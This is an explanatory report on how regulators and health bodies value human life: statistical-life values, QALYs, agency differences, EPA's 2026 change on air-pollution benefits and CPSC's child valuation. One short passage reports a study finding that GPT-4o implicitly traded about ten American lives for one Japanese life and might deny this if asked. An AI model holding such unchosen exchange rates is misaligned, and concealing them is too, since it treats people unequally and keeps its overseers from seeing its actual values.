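# Inconsistent Values of Human Life Across AI Systems

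## What it means to put a value on a life

Governments, companies and hospitals regularly trade a risk of death against money, time or some other goal. A transport ministry decides whether a crash barrier is worth its cost, a health service decides whether to buy a drug, and a carmaker decides how much braking hardware to install. Each decision implies a value for preventing a death, even if nobody writes it down, and these values differ widely between agencies, hazards and countries. AI systems have begun to take over parts of this work. They drive vehicles, raise medical alarms, support military targeting and draft regulations, and in any of these tasks a system may keep using an existing value or introduce a new one that nobody chose. Whether differences between these values matter depends partly on what kind of number each one is, and several kinds have nearly the same name.

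### The value of a statistical life

The usual official measure is the *value of a statistical life*, or VSL, which British departments call the value of a prevented fatality. It is the amount a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose that 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year from some pollutant, and that on average they would pay $1,400 each to remove it. The group would then pay 10,000 × $1,400, or $14 million, to prevent one expected death. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same calculation for one person, as willingness to pay divided by the change in risk, which here is $1,400 ÷ 0.0001. The example is invented, but the result is close to the current figure of $14.2 million in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance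 on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which applies to American road and rail rules, among others.

The one death in this calculation is an expected value. If the 10,000 risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody in the group would have died even without the risk reduction, and about a 26% chance that two or more would have. Nobody could identify anyone the $14 million saved. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* warns that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency has proposed a new name for the measure because the old one makes people think of being forced to choose between their money and their life. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, gives officials a similar warning and instructs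 them not to use the figures for emergencies or rescues.

The VSL is a rate that holds for small risks, and it can't simply be multiplied up to large ones. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the philosopher Wolff illustrates this with Russian roulette. Many people would play for a pound if the gun had two million barrels and one bullet. If attitudes to risk were linear, the same people would have to accept a million pounds to play with a gun that had two barrels, and it seems hard to call them irrational for refusing. By contrast, multiplying up overstates what most people could pay to avoid a large risk, since few of the 10,000 people in the example could find $14 million to avoid certain death, however much they wanted to.

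People also respond differently when they know who is in danger. Wolff observes that when miners are trapped underground, the authorities rarely even mention the cost of rescue. But the distinction between a statistical death and a real one is less sharp than this example suggests. When Wolff was writing, about 3,500 people died on British roads each year, and anyone could predict the next year's total to within a few hundred, though not who would die. The unclear distinction matters for machines because a braking rule that engineers install in 100,000 cars concerns statistical deaths when they set it, but a particular pedestrian when a car applies it.

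Agencies put a price on deaths long before they asked what people would pay to avoid them. Until about 1980, American regulators used lost earnings plus some other costs, which they called the "cost of death". Wolff points out that valuing people by what they produce can give a negative value to someone who is retired and needs care. In *How the US government assigns monetary value to human life*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi described to Merrefield how the method changed. The White House budget office had rejected a rule on hazardous chemicals at work because its costs exceeded its benefits. Viscusi replaced the cost of death, a few hundred thousand dollars, with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of three to four million, based on the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. The estimated benefits grew tenfold, though the rule would prevent the same number of deaths, and the White House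 approved it the day after the analysis arrived.

The VSL is an imprecise measure. Wolff cites labour-market studies whose estimates run from $0.7 million to $16.3 million in 1997 dollars, so an agency that sets an official figure is choosing from a wide range.

### Life-years and QALYs

A VSL gives every prevented death the same value, whether the person is 20 or 85. Analysts who want to count the time gained use the *life-year*, which is one year of life gained, or the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which weights each year by its quality, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of a 55-year-old woman whose illness reduces her quality of life to 0.61. Three more years in that state equal 1.83 QALYs. A treatment that gave her five years at 0.97 would provide 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02.

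Analysts often derive prices for these units by dividing the VSL by expected remaining years of life. In *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, Kearsley (2026) starts from the US health department's central VSL of $14.1 million. A 40-year-old can expect to live about 41 more years, or 23.1 after discounting at 3% a year, which gives $611,000 per life-year. The same procedure gives $726,000 per QALY. Raising the discount rate to 7% increases the value of a life-year to $1,030,000, even though people's willingness to pay is unchanged. Pega and colleagues caution that such conversions rest on restrictive assumptions that may not hold in practice.

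The unit also affects who counts for more. Suppose one policy prevents the deaths of three people who each have ten years left to live, and another prevents the death of one person with 40 years left. The first policy saves more lives, but the second saves more undiscounted life-years, 40 compared with 30.

### Four numbers that look alike

When a transport department considers a new safety rule, its analysts multiply the number of deaths the rule would prevent by the department's VSL and compare the result with the rule's cost. The VSL here is an input that somebody chose and can be asked to defend.

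The *cost per life saved* is what a measure costs divided by the number of deaths it prevents. In Wolff's example, a widget costs £1 million and saves two statistical lives, so the cost is £500,000 per life. That cost would be the same whether the regulator valued a life at £100,000 or £10 million. The regulator uses the value of a life only to decide whether to install the widget. People who complain that one rule "values life" at fifty times another are often comparing costs per life saved, and may have learned nothing about how regulators value life.

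A health service with a fixed budget also needs a limit on what it will pay per QALY, because money spent on one treatment is taken from other care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments to the health service in England, compares the extra cost of a drug with the QALYs it adds. Under thresholds that NICE adopted in 2026, it normally looks for a cost of no more than £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. If the budget were spent where it did the most good, the right limit would be the cost of the last life saved or QALY gained with that budget, which economists call the shadow price.

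Other parts of the same government use £70,000 per QALY, which need not contradict the lower figure. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) gives the example of the health department, which used £70,000 to appraise a rise in the legal age for buying tobacco. Suppose a drug and a public-health rule both cost £50,000 per QALY, and the health service can buy QALYs elsewhere for £30,000. Spending £1 million on the drug gains 20 QALYs but means other patients lose about 33. If the rule's costs fall on the wider economy, it takes nothing from those patients. An official who thinks a QALY is worth £70,000 to society can therefore consistently approve the rule and refuse the drug. The two decisions together may suggest that the health budget is too small, but neither body is responsible for setting it.

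According to POST, the £70,000 figure estimates value to society, while NICE's range reflects a limited budget and what else it could buy. This justifies the difference only to the extent that NICE's range accurately reflects those alternatives. The 2026 increase followed a pharmaceuticals arrangement between the UK and the US, with the stated aims of widening access to medicines and supporting the industry. Neither aim is a measure of the care that new drugs displace. In *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, Cubi-Molla, Mott and colleagues (2023) distinguish three things: what society would pay for health, what the budget could otherwise buy, and the threshold that officials apply, which may match neither.

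An *exchange rate* is how much of one outcome a decision-maker treats as equal to another. Dollars per life is one example, but the exchange rates that cause the most trouble compare one group's lives with another's, with or without money involved. In 2003 the EPA tried out a value of $2.3 million for older people and $3.7 million for younger ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010). At those values, about eight older lives equal five younger ones. Critics called it a "senior death discount" and the agency dropped it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's guidance valued a child's life at twice an adult's, until a notice in the Federal Register (2026) withdrew the guidance.

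Such rates can also appear in AI systems. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, many forced choices and fitted a curve to its answers. The curve implies that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a rate that presumably nobody at OpenAI chose. The model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

### Implicit valuation

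An *implicit valuation* is the value of life that would explain a system's choices, whether or not anyone chose that value. The idea is much older than language models. Parman (2017), in *Regulation of Markets, Spring 2017*, recounts how Jack Carlson's 1963 dissertation examined a B-58 bomber ejection capsule that would cost $80 million to design and save one to three lives a year. Carlson calculated that these figures implied a value of at least $1.17 million to $9 million for a pilot's life. A price on something else can also imply a value of life. ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for an American body that advises on administrative procedure, mentions that nuclear regulators priced radiation exposure at $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of collective dose. By one calculation, that came to $7.4 million per death averted.

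The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose a hospital alarm calls a nurse whenever the call has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a death, and each call uses $200 of staff time. That threshold implies a value of $200,000 per life, though the figure appears nowhere in the code.

A single decision gives only a bound on the value someone places on a life. If cost and deaths were all that counted, someone who accepts a measure at $2 million per life values a life at $2 million or more, and someone who refuses it values a life at less. But other considerations can affect the decision. The designer of the hospital alarm may have set the threshold to keep nurses from getting more calls than they could handle, in which case the $200,000 reflects a shortage of nurses and is closer to NICE's cut-off than to anyone's opinion of what a life is worth.

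To infer a value from a choice, one also has to know what the chooser believed. *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* applies the method to nine countries, using the timing of their lockdowns as evidence of the relative prices that governments put on citizens' lives. But a government that acted late may have cared less about those lives, or may have thought the virus less dangerous than it was. In Wolff's example, a person who drinks hemlock may still want to live for a long time if they believe it is a vitamin tonic. Similarly, a car that fails to brake may have misclassified a pedestrian as a shadow.

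Even when a government body publishes a value for a life, researchers still have to infer the value it acts on from its decisions. Cubi-Molla and colleagues note that England's transport department does not carry out every project whose benefits exceed its costs, and that it publishes no rule for choosing among them. The value it acts on may well be lower than the one in its manual.

### Incoherence at three levels

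*Incoherence* means trading the same goods at different rates without a reason for the difference. Viscusi, for instance, found that people considered five deaths from bladder cancer about as bad as six traffic deaths, a premium of about 20%. A regulator who adopted that premium would value the two kinds of death differently but would not be incoherent, because the illness that comes before a cancer death is a reason for the difference.

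A single AI system can value lives inconsistently. A language model might weigh lives one way when writing a news article and another way when ranking patients, even if nothing about the two tasks (its *deployment contexts*) justifies the difference. People are also inconsistent. Wolff reports that survey respondents will offer the same sum for a larger cut in risk as for a smaller one, and will pay more for a reduction in two steps than for the same reduction in one. Some official values of life come from these surveys.

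One owner's systems can also be incoherent as a group, even if each is consistent by itself. A company's delivery vans might imply one value for a life and its warehouse safety monitor another. The nearest parallel is government departments. Cubi-Molla and colleagues compared six countries and found that health departments generally use lower values than transport and environment departments do. In their model, a government has divided its money well when one more pound would add equally to welfare, though not necessarily to health, in every department. A road scheme that prevents fewer deaths per pound than a hospital may still deserve its funding because it also shortens journeys, so a gap between departments is a reason to suspect incoherence but doesn't prove it.

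Independent actors, such as two carmakers or two countries, may also value lives differently. Pega and colleagues scale the VSL in proportion to national income, so their estimates are lower for poorer countries by construction. People in those countries have less to spend on everything, including safety. This may be troubling, but the word "incoherence" doesn't fit well because no single decision-maker holds both values.

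The arguments about waste and exploitation depend on whether the inconsistency lies within one agent, among systems with one owner, or among independent actors. The classic risk for a single incoherent agent is the *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with less than it began with. The more ordinary concern for an owner of several systems is that moving money from a system that pays a high price per life to one that stops at a low price might save more people for the same total. Independent actors have no common budget to move. Profiting from their differences would require *arbitrage*, which is profit from two parties that trade the same thing at different prices, and this is possible only if there is something the two can trade.

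## How official values differ between regulators

US government agencies use fairly similar official values for preventing a death. For 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a VSL of $14.0 million, almost the same as the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, uses $12.6 million, according to its *Regulatory Analysis*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes its value as $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and leaves its analysts to update it. Adjusting for consumer prices alone would bring it to about $11.8 million in 2025 dollars, and also allowing for rising incomes makes it about $12 million.

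The table also lists three values per QALY, two of them British. The conversion uses $1.32 to the pound, roughly the 2025 average, without adjusting for British inflation.

| Body | Published value | Base year | In 2025 US dollars | Kind of number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 | $14.2 million | VSL | Department of Transportation |
| US Department of Health and Human Services | $14.0 million | 2025 | $14.0 million | VSL | Kearsley |
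| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $12.6 million | 2025 | $12.6 million | VSL, used to price radiation doses | NRC |
| US Environmental Protection Agency | $7.4 million | 2006 | about $12 million | VSL | EPA |
| US Department of Health and Human Services | $726,000 per QALY | 2025 | $726,000 | Value of a QALY, derived from the VSL | Kearsley |
| UK government departments | £70,000 per QALY | as published | about $92,000 | Value of a QALY to society | POST |
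| NICE (England) | £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY | 2026 | about $33,000 to $46,000 | Limit on what a health budget will pay | NICE |

HHS's value per QALY is almost eight times the £70,000 used by British departments, although both are the same kind of number. Part of the gap comes from discounting. HHS divides its VSL by 19.5, the discounted number of QALYs that a 40-year-old can expect. Dividing by the undiscounted 33.6 would give about $420,000, which is still more than four times the British figure, and American incomes are far less than four times British ones. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the studies and methods that each government chose. NICE's range is even lower, but it is a budget limit rather than a competing estimate.

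### How an agency arrives at a figure

Most of the evidence behind the American values comes from pay. In a *wage-risk* study, economists compare the earnings of workers in jobs with different death rates, after allowing for education, experience and other factors they can measure. Suppose two jobs are alike except that each year one pays $500 more and kills one more worker in every 25,000. Together, 25,000 workers in the riskier job receive an extra $12.5 million a year for accepting one more expected death, so the estimated VSL would be $12.5 million. Economists can do something similar with purchases, and EPA gives the examples of smoke detectors and optional safety equipment on cars.

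These studies have the advantage of using real choices that people make with their own money. But the calculation works only if workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are, and if the extra $500 is for the danger and not for noise, night shifts or other factors missing from the data. The studies also leave out children and retired people and mostly cover accidents, whereas an air-pollution rule prevents deaths from heart and lung disease.

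Researchers can use surveys, which economists call *stated-preference* studies, to ask about any risk and any group, including the respondent's own children. But respondents don't have to pay the sums they name, and they answer inconsistently in the ways that Wolff described. In 2007, EPA's Science Advisory Board recommended using both kinds of evidence because each has faults, according to the Congressional Research Service.

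The agencies base their values on different mixes of studies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission compared three agencies in its Federal Register guidance (2024). EPA relies on 26 studies, 21 of them wage-risk studies. The Department of Transportation uses only wage-risk studies. HHS uses six wage-risk studies, a meta-analysis of wage-risk results, and three surveys.

Kearsley reports that HHS's low and high estimates for 2025 are $6.5 million and $21.3 million. Every other VSL in the table falls well inside that range, so the gap of about $2 million between Transportation's and EPA's values is much smaller than the uncertainty in either one.

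Once an agency has chosen its studies, it mostly updates the result by formula. HHS starts from a review that put the VSL at $9.0 million in 2013, the midpoint of a range from $4.2 million to $13.7 million. Its yearly adjustments for consumer prices and real earnings have added about 55% since then. HHS assumes an *income elasticity* of 1.0, meaning that a 1% rise in real incomes raises people's willingness to pay for safety by 1%. On that assumption, the VSL will reach $15.6 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars, even without new studies. Transportation's figure has risen in much the same way, from $9.1 million in 2012.

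EPA has gone the longest without re-examining the evidence for its figure, which rests on studies from 1974 to 1991. In 2011, its science advisers reviewed a proposed new approach, but the agency still describes the resulting guidance as under development.

The NRC also converts the VSL into a value per person-rem, because its analysts usually start with a radiation dose rather than a number of deaths. They multiply the $12.6 million VSL by 0.00058, the estimated chance of a fatal cancer per person-rem, to get about $7,300. In 1995 the same calculation used $3 million and a risk of 0.00073, which gives $2,190. According to the NRC's *NUREG-1530, Rev. 1*, the commission rounded this to the nearest thousand, $2,000. The rounding lowered the value of every death in the commission's analyses by about 9%, a reduction that the VSL alone doesn't show.

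### What the White House requires

No law or order sets one VSL for the whole government. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* explains that an executive order has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, and that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees this work. OMB's main instructions, issued in 2003 as Circular A-4, note that most VSL estimates lay between $1 million and $10 million, and let each agency choose its own figure if it explains the choice. But analysts should not adjust the VSL for the age of the people a rule protects, though they can present a second estimate in life-years.

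The Biden administration issued a draft revision of the 2003 circular in April 2023 and a final version that November. Among other changes, the revision recommended values for children's health at least as large as those for adults. The Trump administration revoked the revision in 2025 and reinstated the 2003 circular, which HHS and EPA cite in their 2026 documents. The administration also extended OMB's oversight to independent commissions, which had considered themselves exempt.

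Some who reviewed the draft for OMB think the old circular needs replacing. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports a revision with some caveats. Viscusi criticized the Biden version at length but agreed with the decision to reopen the circular, and has suggested how a new version could avoid the same problems.

### The gap in 2009 and since

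American agencies used to disagree much more. In 2009 the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $6.0 million and the EPA at nearly $7.9 million, about 30% more. To justify a rule that cost $100 million and had no other benefits, Transportation would have needed to prevent 17 deaths and the EPA 13. Until February 2008 the gap was wider, because Transportation was using $3.0 million, a figure its officials then called "seriously out of date".

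For a few years, offices within EPA also used different values. The Congressional Research Service reports that from 2004 the agency's air office used about $7 million for most of its rules, while its water office used $9 million in one rule and $8.5 million in another, all in 2008 dollars. EPA said that the air office was drawing on newer research. A co-author of one of the studies objected that the office had no scientific basis for taking the midpoint between the 25th percentile of one set of estimates and the 75th percentile of another. This is one of the clearest cases of incoherence in the official record, because the two offices belonged to one agency and the difference had nothing to do with how people died. EPA later returned to a single figure.

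The agencies' values have since converged. The Consumer Product Safety Commission adjusted three of them to 2022 dollars and income levels and got $11.0 million for EPA, $12.3 million for HHS and $12.5 million for Transportation. The highest was about 14% above the lowest, and in the 2025 figures the difference is roughly 18%. Transportation, which used to have the lower value, now has the highest.

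The commission found the similarity notable because the three agencies had reviewed the research at different times and by different criteria. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but all three agencies rely heavily on wage-risk studies, so a flaw common to those studies would distort all three values. Agencies that share a VSL may also still spend different amounts per life saved, because those amounts depend partly on which rules they issue.

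### EPA stops pricing deaths from fine particles and ozone

An official value affects a decision only if analysts apply it. In January 2026, EPA issued a rule on new gas turbines and announced in the accompanying analysis that it would no longer monetize the health benefits of reducing fine particles (PM2.5) and ozone. According to the agency, those benefits had made up most or all of the monetized benefits of many air rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants.

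EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) still reports costs in dollars and emissions in tons, but describes health effects without quantifying them. The rule tightens limits on nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, for some turbines and loosens them for certain large, efficient ones. The yearly estimates through 2032 add up to between a net cut of about 765 tons and a net increase of about 220 tons. The rule saves operators a net $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate, mainly because efficient turbines burn less fuel. The analysis counts fuel savings over each turbine's full 30-year life but emissions only through 2032. It links fine particles to premature death, especially among people with chronic heart or lung disease, but doesn't estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent or cause.

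The EPA has not changed its VSL, so headlines such as AllMind's *The EPA just valued a human life at $0* are wrong if taken literally. On its VSL web page, last updated on January 26, two weeks after the turbine rule came out, the agency still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars for any analysis that quantifies the benefit of preventing deaths. A drinking-water rule, for example, could still use that figure. But for fine particles and ozone, the agency has dropped the whole calculation, including the number of deaths.

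The headline is closer to the truth about the arithmetic. Leaving a benefit out of a rule's total costs and benefits in dollars gives the same result as valuing it at zero. The introduction to *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania regulation publication *The Regulatory Review*, describes EPA as having decided "in effect" to give these benefits no monetary value. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, complains that the agency will "ignore the value of lives saved". An administrator can still read the description of the health effects and give them some weight, but without an estimate of deaths, nobody outside the agency can work out how much.

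EPA's stated reason is that its old figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". It particularly objects to *benefit-per-ton* estimates, which give each ton of a pollutant an average dollar value. A ton released upwind of a city does more harm than one released over empty country, and how much of it turns into fine particles depends on the local weather and chemistry. EPA also argues that as the air gets cleaner, the effects of the remaining pollution become harder to measure. It plans to look into separating the harm above its legal air-quality standards from any harm below them. It also plans to resume monetizing once it is confident in its models, but has set no date for doing so.

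These are real problems with the estimates, but they are a better reason to widen the ranges than to leave the benefits out. Caroline Cecot, a law professor, makes this case in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, arguing that EPA has cited no new evidence against the link between pollution and death, and that omitting a large benefit predictably makes protective rules look worse. She quotes the economist Alan Krupnick as saying that "costs are uncertain, too". In the turbine analysis, for example, EPA didn't know how many large, efficient turbines companies would build, so it assumed between two and four in each five-year period and reported the savings as a range.

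The agency's spokeswomen have replied that it still considers the health effects and that "dollars and cents don't define" their worth. Cecot answers that uncounted benefits carry less weight when compared with costs in dollars. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, likewise argues that the new approach makes the analysis favor weaker rules.

EPA also cites uncertainty about how to value mortality. If that were a reason to stop monetizing deaths from ozone, it would apply equally to deaths from contaminated water, for which EPA still uses the VSL. The agency's case therefore has to rest on its air-specific objection to the models that link tons of pollution to deaths.

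When an agency can't estimate a benefit, Circular A-4 offers *break-even analysis*, in which the analyst calculates how large the missing benefit or harm would have to be to change the conclusion. At $12 million per death, between three and seven additional deaths would cancel the turbine rule's net savings. This calculation doesn't require predicting the number of deaths, so the doubts about EPA's models are not a reason to skip it.

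The turbine rule is too small to judge the change by. When EPA proposed stricter limits in 2024, it estimated their health benefits with the old per-ton method (EPA, 2024). The estimate was as high as $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule requires much less of operators, so that figure doesn't measure what the final analysis left out. Larger sums are at stake in larger rules. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimated the health cost of repealing federal standards for light-duty vehicles and power plants at about $780 billion. Outsiders can still publish such estimates, but EPA doesn't have to include them in its own analyses.

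### The Consumer Product Safety Commission's value for children

In March 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) voted 3 to 2 for guidance that set the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $13.0 million for adults, which was HHS's figure, and $26.0 million for children, both in 2023 dollars. The CPSC regulates goods such as window blinds, dressers and small magnets, and many of the deaths it tries to prevent are children's.

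The commission argued that a single value understates what people will pay to protect children. Two literature reviews had found five publications that compared values for children and adults, mostly by asking parents what they would pay to reduce a risk to themselves or to their child. The ratio of the child's value to the adult's ran from 1.2 to 2.9, with a midpoint of about 2. The lowest ratio came from a survey in Milan that found no statistically significant difference. The commission admitted that there were few good studies, and that what parents will pay for a child's safety isn't quite the same as the child's own willingness to pay. It also pointed to laws that direct it to prioritize vulnerable people, including children.

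Doubling the value can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. A critique by Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, puts deaths from the cords of custom window coverings at about nine a year. A rule that prevented all nine would have benefits of $117 million a year at $13 million per life and $234 million at $26 million. If it cost $150 million, it would pass only at the higher value. Commissioner Trumka welcomed the change in *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value* and expected it to produce more protective rules. Kniesner and Viscusi thought the agency was changing its method to make its policies look better. Feldman and Dziak, the two commissioners who voted against the guidance, warned in *Joint Statement of Commissioners Peter A Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) that rules relying on the higher value would protect nobody because courts would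 strike them down.

The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In a statement the same day, CPSC (2026) accused its predecessors of "double-counting the lives of children". The Federal Register notice gives four reasons: other agencies use one value for all ages, the evidence is thin, a cutoff at 18 is arbitrary, and courts might object.

The limited evidence is the best of these reasons. There were few surveys, about half were conducted outside the United States, and they covered cancer, respiratory disease and food poisoning, not accidents with household products. Lisa Robinson of Harvard, who co-wrote the research the commission had relied on, had told it that the ratio was uncertain.

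The cutoff is also hard to defend, because it implies that the value of protecting someone halves on their eighteenth birthday. Robinson had suggested looking at alternatives such as life-years, which would avoid the sudden drop. The commission calculated in 2024 that an infant has 39.7 discounted years to live and an average adult 24.2. An infant's death would therefore count for about 1.6 times as much as an average adult's, and the ratio would shrink as the child grew. The commission rejected life-years partly because it would have had to forecast deaths at every age from a handful of records. The 2026 notice doesn't take up life-years, but it does raise the concern that the reasoning behind the guidance could lead to lower priority for older people.

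The other two reasons are weaker. The commission did differ from other agencies, and $26 million was well above the top of the range in the 2003 circular, which the notice puts at roughly $16 million in 2023 dollars. But the revised circular, which was in force when the commissioners voted, directed agencies to value children's health at least as highly as adults'. The consensus cited in the notice is partly the result of the later revocation of that revision. On the legal risk, the notice cites a 2023 decision that struck down the commission's rule on window coverings, and quotes the court's complaint about arithmetic mistakes. The main analysis for that rule used one value for everyone, with the higher child values only as a check, so the decision gives little indication of how a court would treat a doubled VSL.

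The notice also misdescribes the policy it withdraws. It presents the doubling as something the guidance specified "for purposes of sensitivity analysis", meaning to test whether a different assumption changes the result. The higher value mattered because the 2024 text adopted it for the primary estimate of benefits. The commission could have compromised by keeping one value in its main estimates and reporting the higher one alongside, as it had done in 2022 for window coverings and dressers.

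The commission withdrew the whole document, including a part the notice doesn't criticize, which tied its adult value to HHS's. It has gone back to using a single value for all ages, adjusted for inflation, but the notice doesn't give the amount.

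## How much regulators actually spend to save a life

American agencies' official values of a life now differ by less than 20%, but the cost per life saved varies by a factor of a thousand or more across the rules and treatments that prevent deaths. In *Value of a Life*, Graham and Vaupel (1981) compared 57 lifesaving programs and found large disparities between agencies in cost per life saved, and even larger ones in cost per life-year. They also found that, within a broad range, the value assigned to a life usually didn't change the policy conclusion. Presumably most of the programs were so cheap or so expensive that any plausible value would have led to the same conclusion.

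### The survey of 587 measures

The widest comparison is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tengs, Adams and colleagues, a Harvard team that included Graham. They collected publicly available economic analyses of measures that lower some Americans' risk of premature death, from vaccinations and advice on quitting smoking to fire prevention and limits on benzene. They included only analyses in English that gave figures for both costs and effects.

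The original analysts had counted costs and benefits in different ways, so the team set common definitions and revised the published estimates to fit them where it could. It measured costs to society, whoever paid them, minus savings such as avoided medical bills, and measured effects in life-years gained, discounted at 5% a year.

The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year saved. The median was $19,000 for medicine and $48,000 for injury reduction, but $2.8 million for toxin control, which covers substances such as asbestos, arsenic and radioactive materials. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per life-year. At HHS's current value of $611,000 per life-year, the median medical measure would easily pass a cost-benefit test and the median toxin control would fail, with or without an adjustment for inflation.

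Each measure counts once in these medians, however much money it uses, so they describe the list and not the country's spending. *Dying Too Soon* (1997), Tengs's report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a free-market think tank, gives the sums behind some of the ratios. Screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease, and treating those who had it, cost $182,000 a year and gained 769 life-years, at $236 each. Heart transplants cost about $253 million a year and gained about 1,600 life-years, at $158,000 each. A ban on asbestos in automatic transmissions would cost only $22,112 a year, but more than $66 million per life-year, because it would gain one life-year every 3,000 years. Far more money could be moved from transplants than from the ban, although transplants cost about 400 times less per life-year.

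The entry for school-bus seat belts contains an error. According to the report, belts on 3% of buses cost about $1.6 million a year and save one child's life a year, at a cost of $2.8 million per life-year. But saving one child gains about 19 life-years even after discounting at 5%, so the cost should be about $83,000 per life-year. The $2.8 million figure would be right only if the belts saved one child roughly every 34 years. Depending on which figure is wrong, the measure is either not far above the list's median cost or as expensive as a typical toxin control.

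### The estimate of 60,000 lives a year

Tengs and Graham then asked how many more deaths the same money could prevent. Their 1996 study, *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, covered the 185 measures for which they had national figures. They first estimated how fully each measure was already implemented. Screening all Black newborns for sickle cell disease, for example, would cost $226,876 a year, and 80% were already screened, so current spending was about $181,500. By this method, the 185 measures together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved an estimated 592,000 life-years, an average of about $36,000 per life-year.

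They then imagined spending the $21.4 billion again. They started with the measure that had the lowest cost per life-year and funded each measure for everyone who could benefit before moving to the next, until the money ran out. This gained 1.23 million life-years, 638,000 more than the actual spending did. The last measure funded cost about $600,000 per life-year, which is the shadow price of a life-year under this budget. Measured in lives, the study put the gain at 60,200 more deaths prevented each year. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as it already did and spend $31.1 billion less. This saving can exceed the entire $21.4 billion only because some of the measures save more money than they cost.

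The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The cost per life-year stays the same as a measure expands. In practice, the 20% of newborns whom a screening program has missed may be harder to reach than the first 80%.
- The estimates of current coverage are accurate. The authors got them by asking experts, two for each measure.
- Money can move freely between hospitals, households, factories and government departments. Nobody controls a budget of this kind, and a chemical company that stops filtering its emissions doesn't send the savings to a maternity ward.

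The result also depends on which measures are included. Tengs repeated the exercise with ten measures that together used $210 million a year and gained 7,645 life-years. Buying the cheapest life-years first raised the gain by 22%, to 9,325, whereas doing so with the full set of 185 measures more than doubled it. The figure of 60,000 is therefore best understood as what an all-powerful planner could have achieved with these measures in the early 1990s, if the experts were right about coverage.

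Graham used the study to argue for regulatory reform. In testimony to Congress, he called the existing allocation "statistical murder" and cited the 60,000 lives as evidence that a smarter regulatory system would protect people better at less cost. The study gives his argument only limited support. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the doctoral thesis behind it and found that medicine accounted for over half of the potential gain, toxin control for about 5%, and moving money within EPA for less than 2%.

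In a separate analysis of 139 proposed government regulations, Tengs found that spending the same $4.11 billion on the best of them would gain 211,000 life-years instead of 94,000. That is a large improvement, but the extra 117,000 life-years are only 18% of the gain in the full study. Tengs later testified that the two papers were "simply not focussed on the EPA".

### Morrall's table of federal rules

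The other famous list covers only federal rules. John Morrall, an economist in the White House office that reviews regulations, published it in 1986 in *A Review of the Record*. He found 44 rules aimed at preventing deaths for which agencies had given reasonably complete figures, of which 26 were final, ten were proposed and eight had been rejected. The selection below comes from his table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety, OSHA regulates workplaces, and the FDA regulates food and drugs. One dollar in 1984 bought about as much as three dollars do now.

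| Rule | Agency | Status in 1986 | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns (1967) | NHTSA | Final | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Airbags or automatic seat belts (1984) | NHTSA | Final | 1,850 | $300,000 |
| Chloroform and related chemicals in drinking water (1979) | EPA | Final | 322 | $300,000 |
| Flammable children's sleepwear (1973) | CPSC | Final | 106 | $1.3 million |
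| Asbestos at work (1972) | OSHA | Final | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Arsenic at work (1978) | OSHA | Final | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| The hormone DES in cattle feed (1979) | FDA | Final | 68 | $132 million |
| Benzene from maleic anhydride plants (1984) | EPA | Rejected | 0.029 | $820 million |
| Formaldehyde at work (1985) | OSHA | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

Morrall began with the agencies' forecasts and changed many of them. When an agency had relied on its highest estimate of a risk, he used a middle estimate or the one that seemed most reliable. When an agency assumed that a safety rule would prevent every accident of some kind, he often assumed it would prevent half of them. He counted 50 avoided hospitalizations, or two avoided permanent disabilities, as one life saved, and he discounted both costs and benefits at 10% a year.

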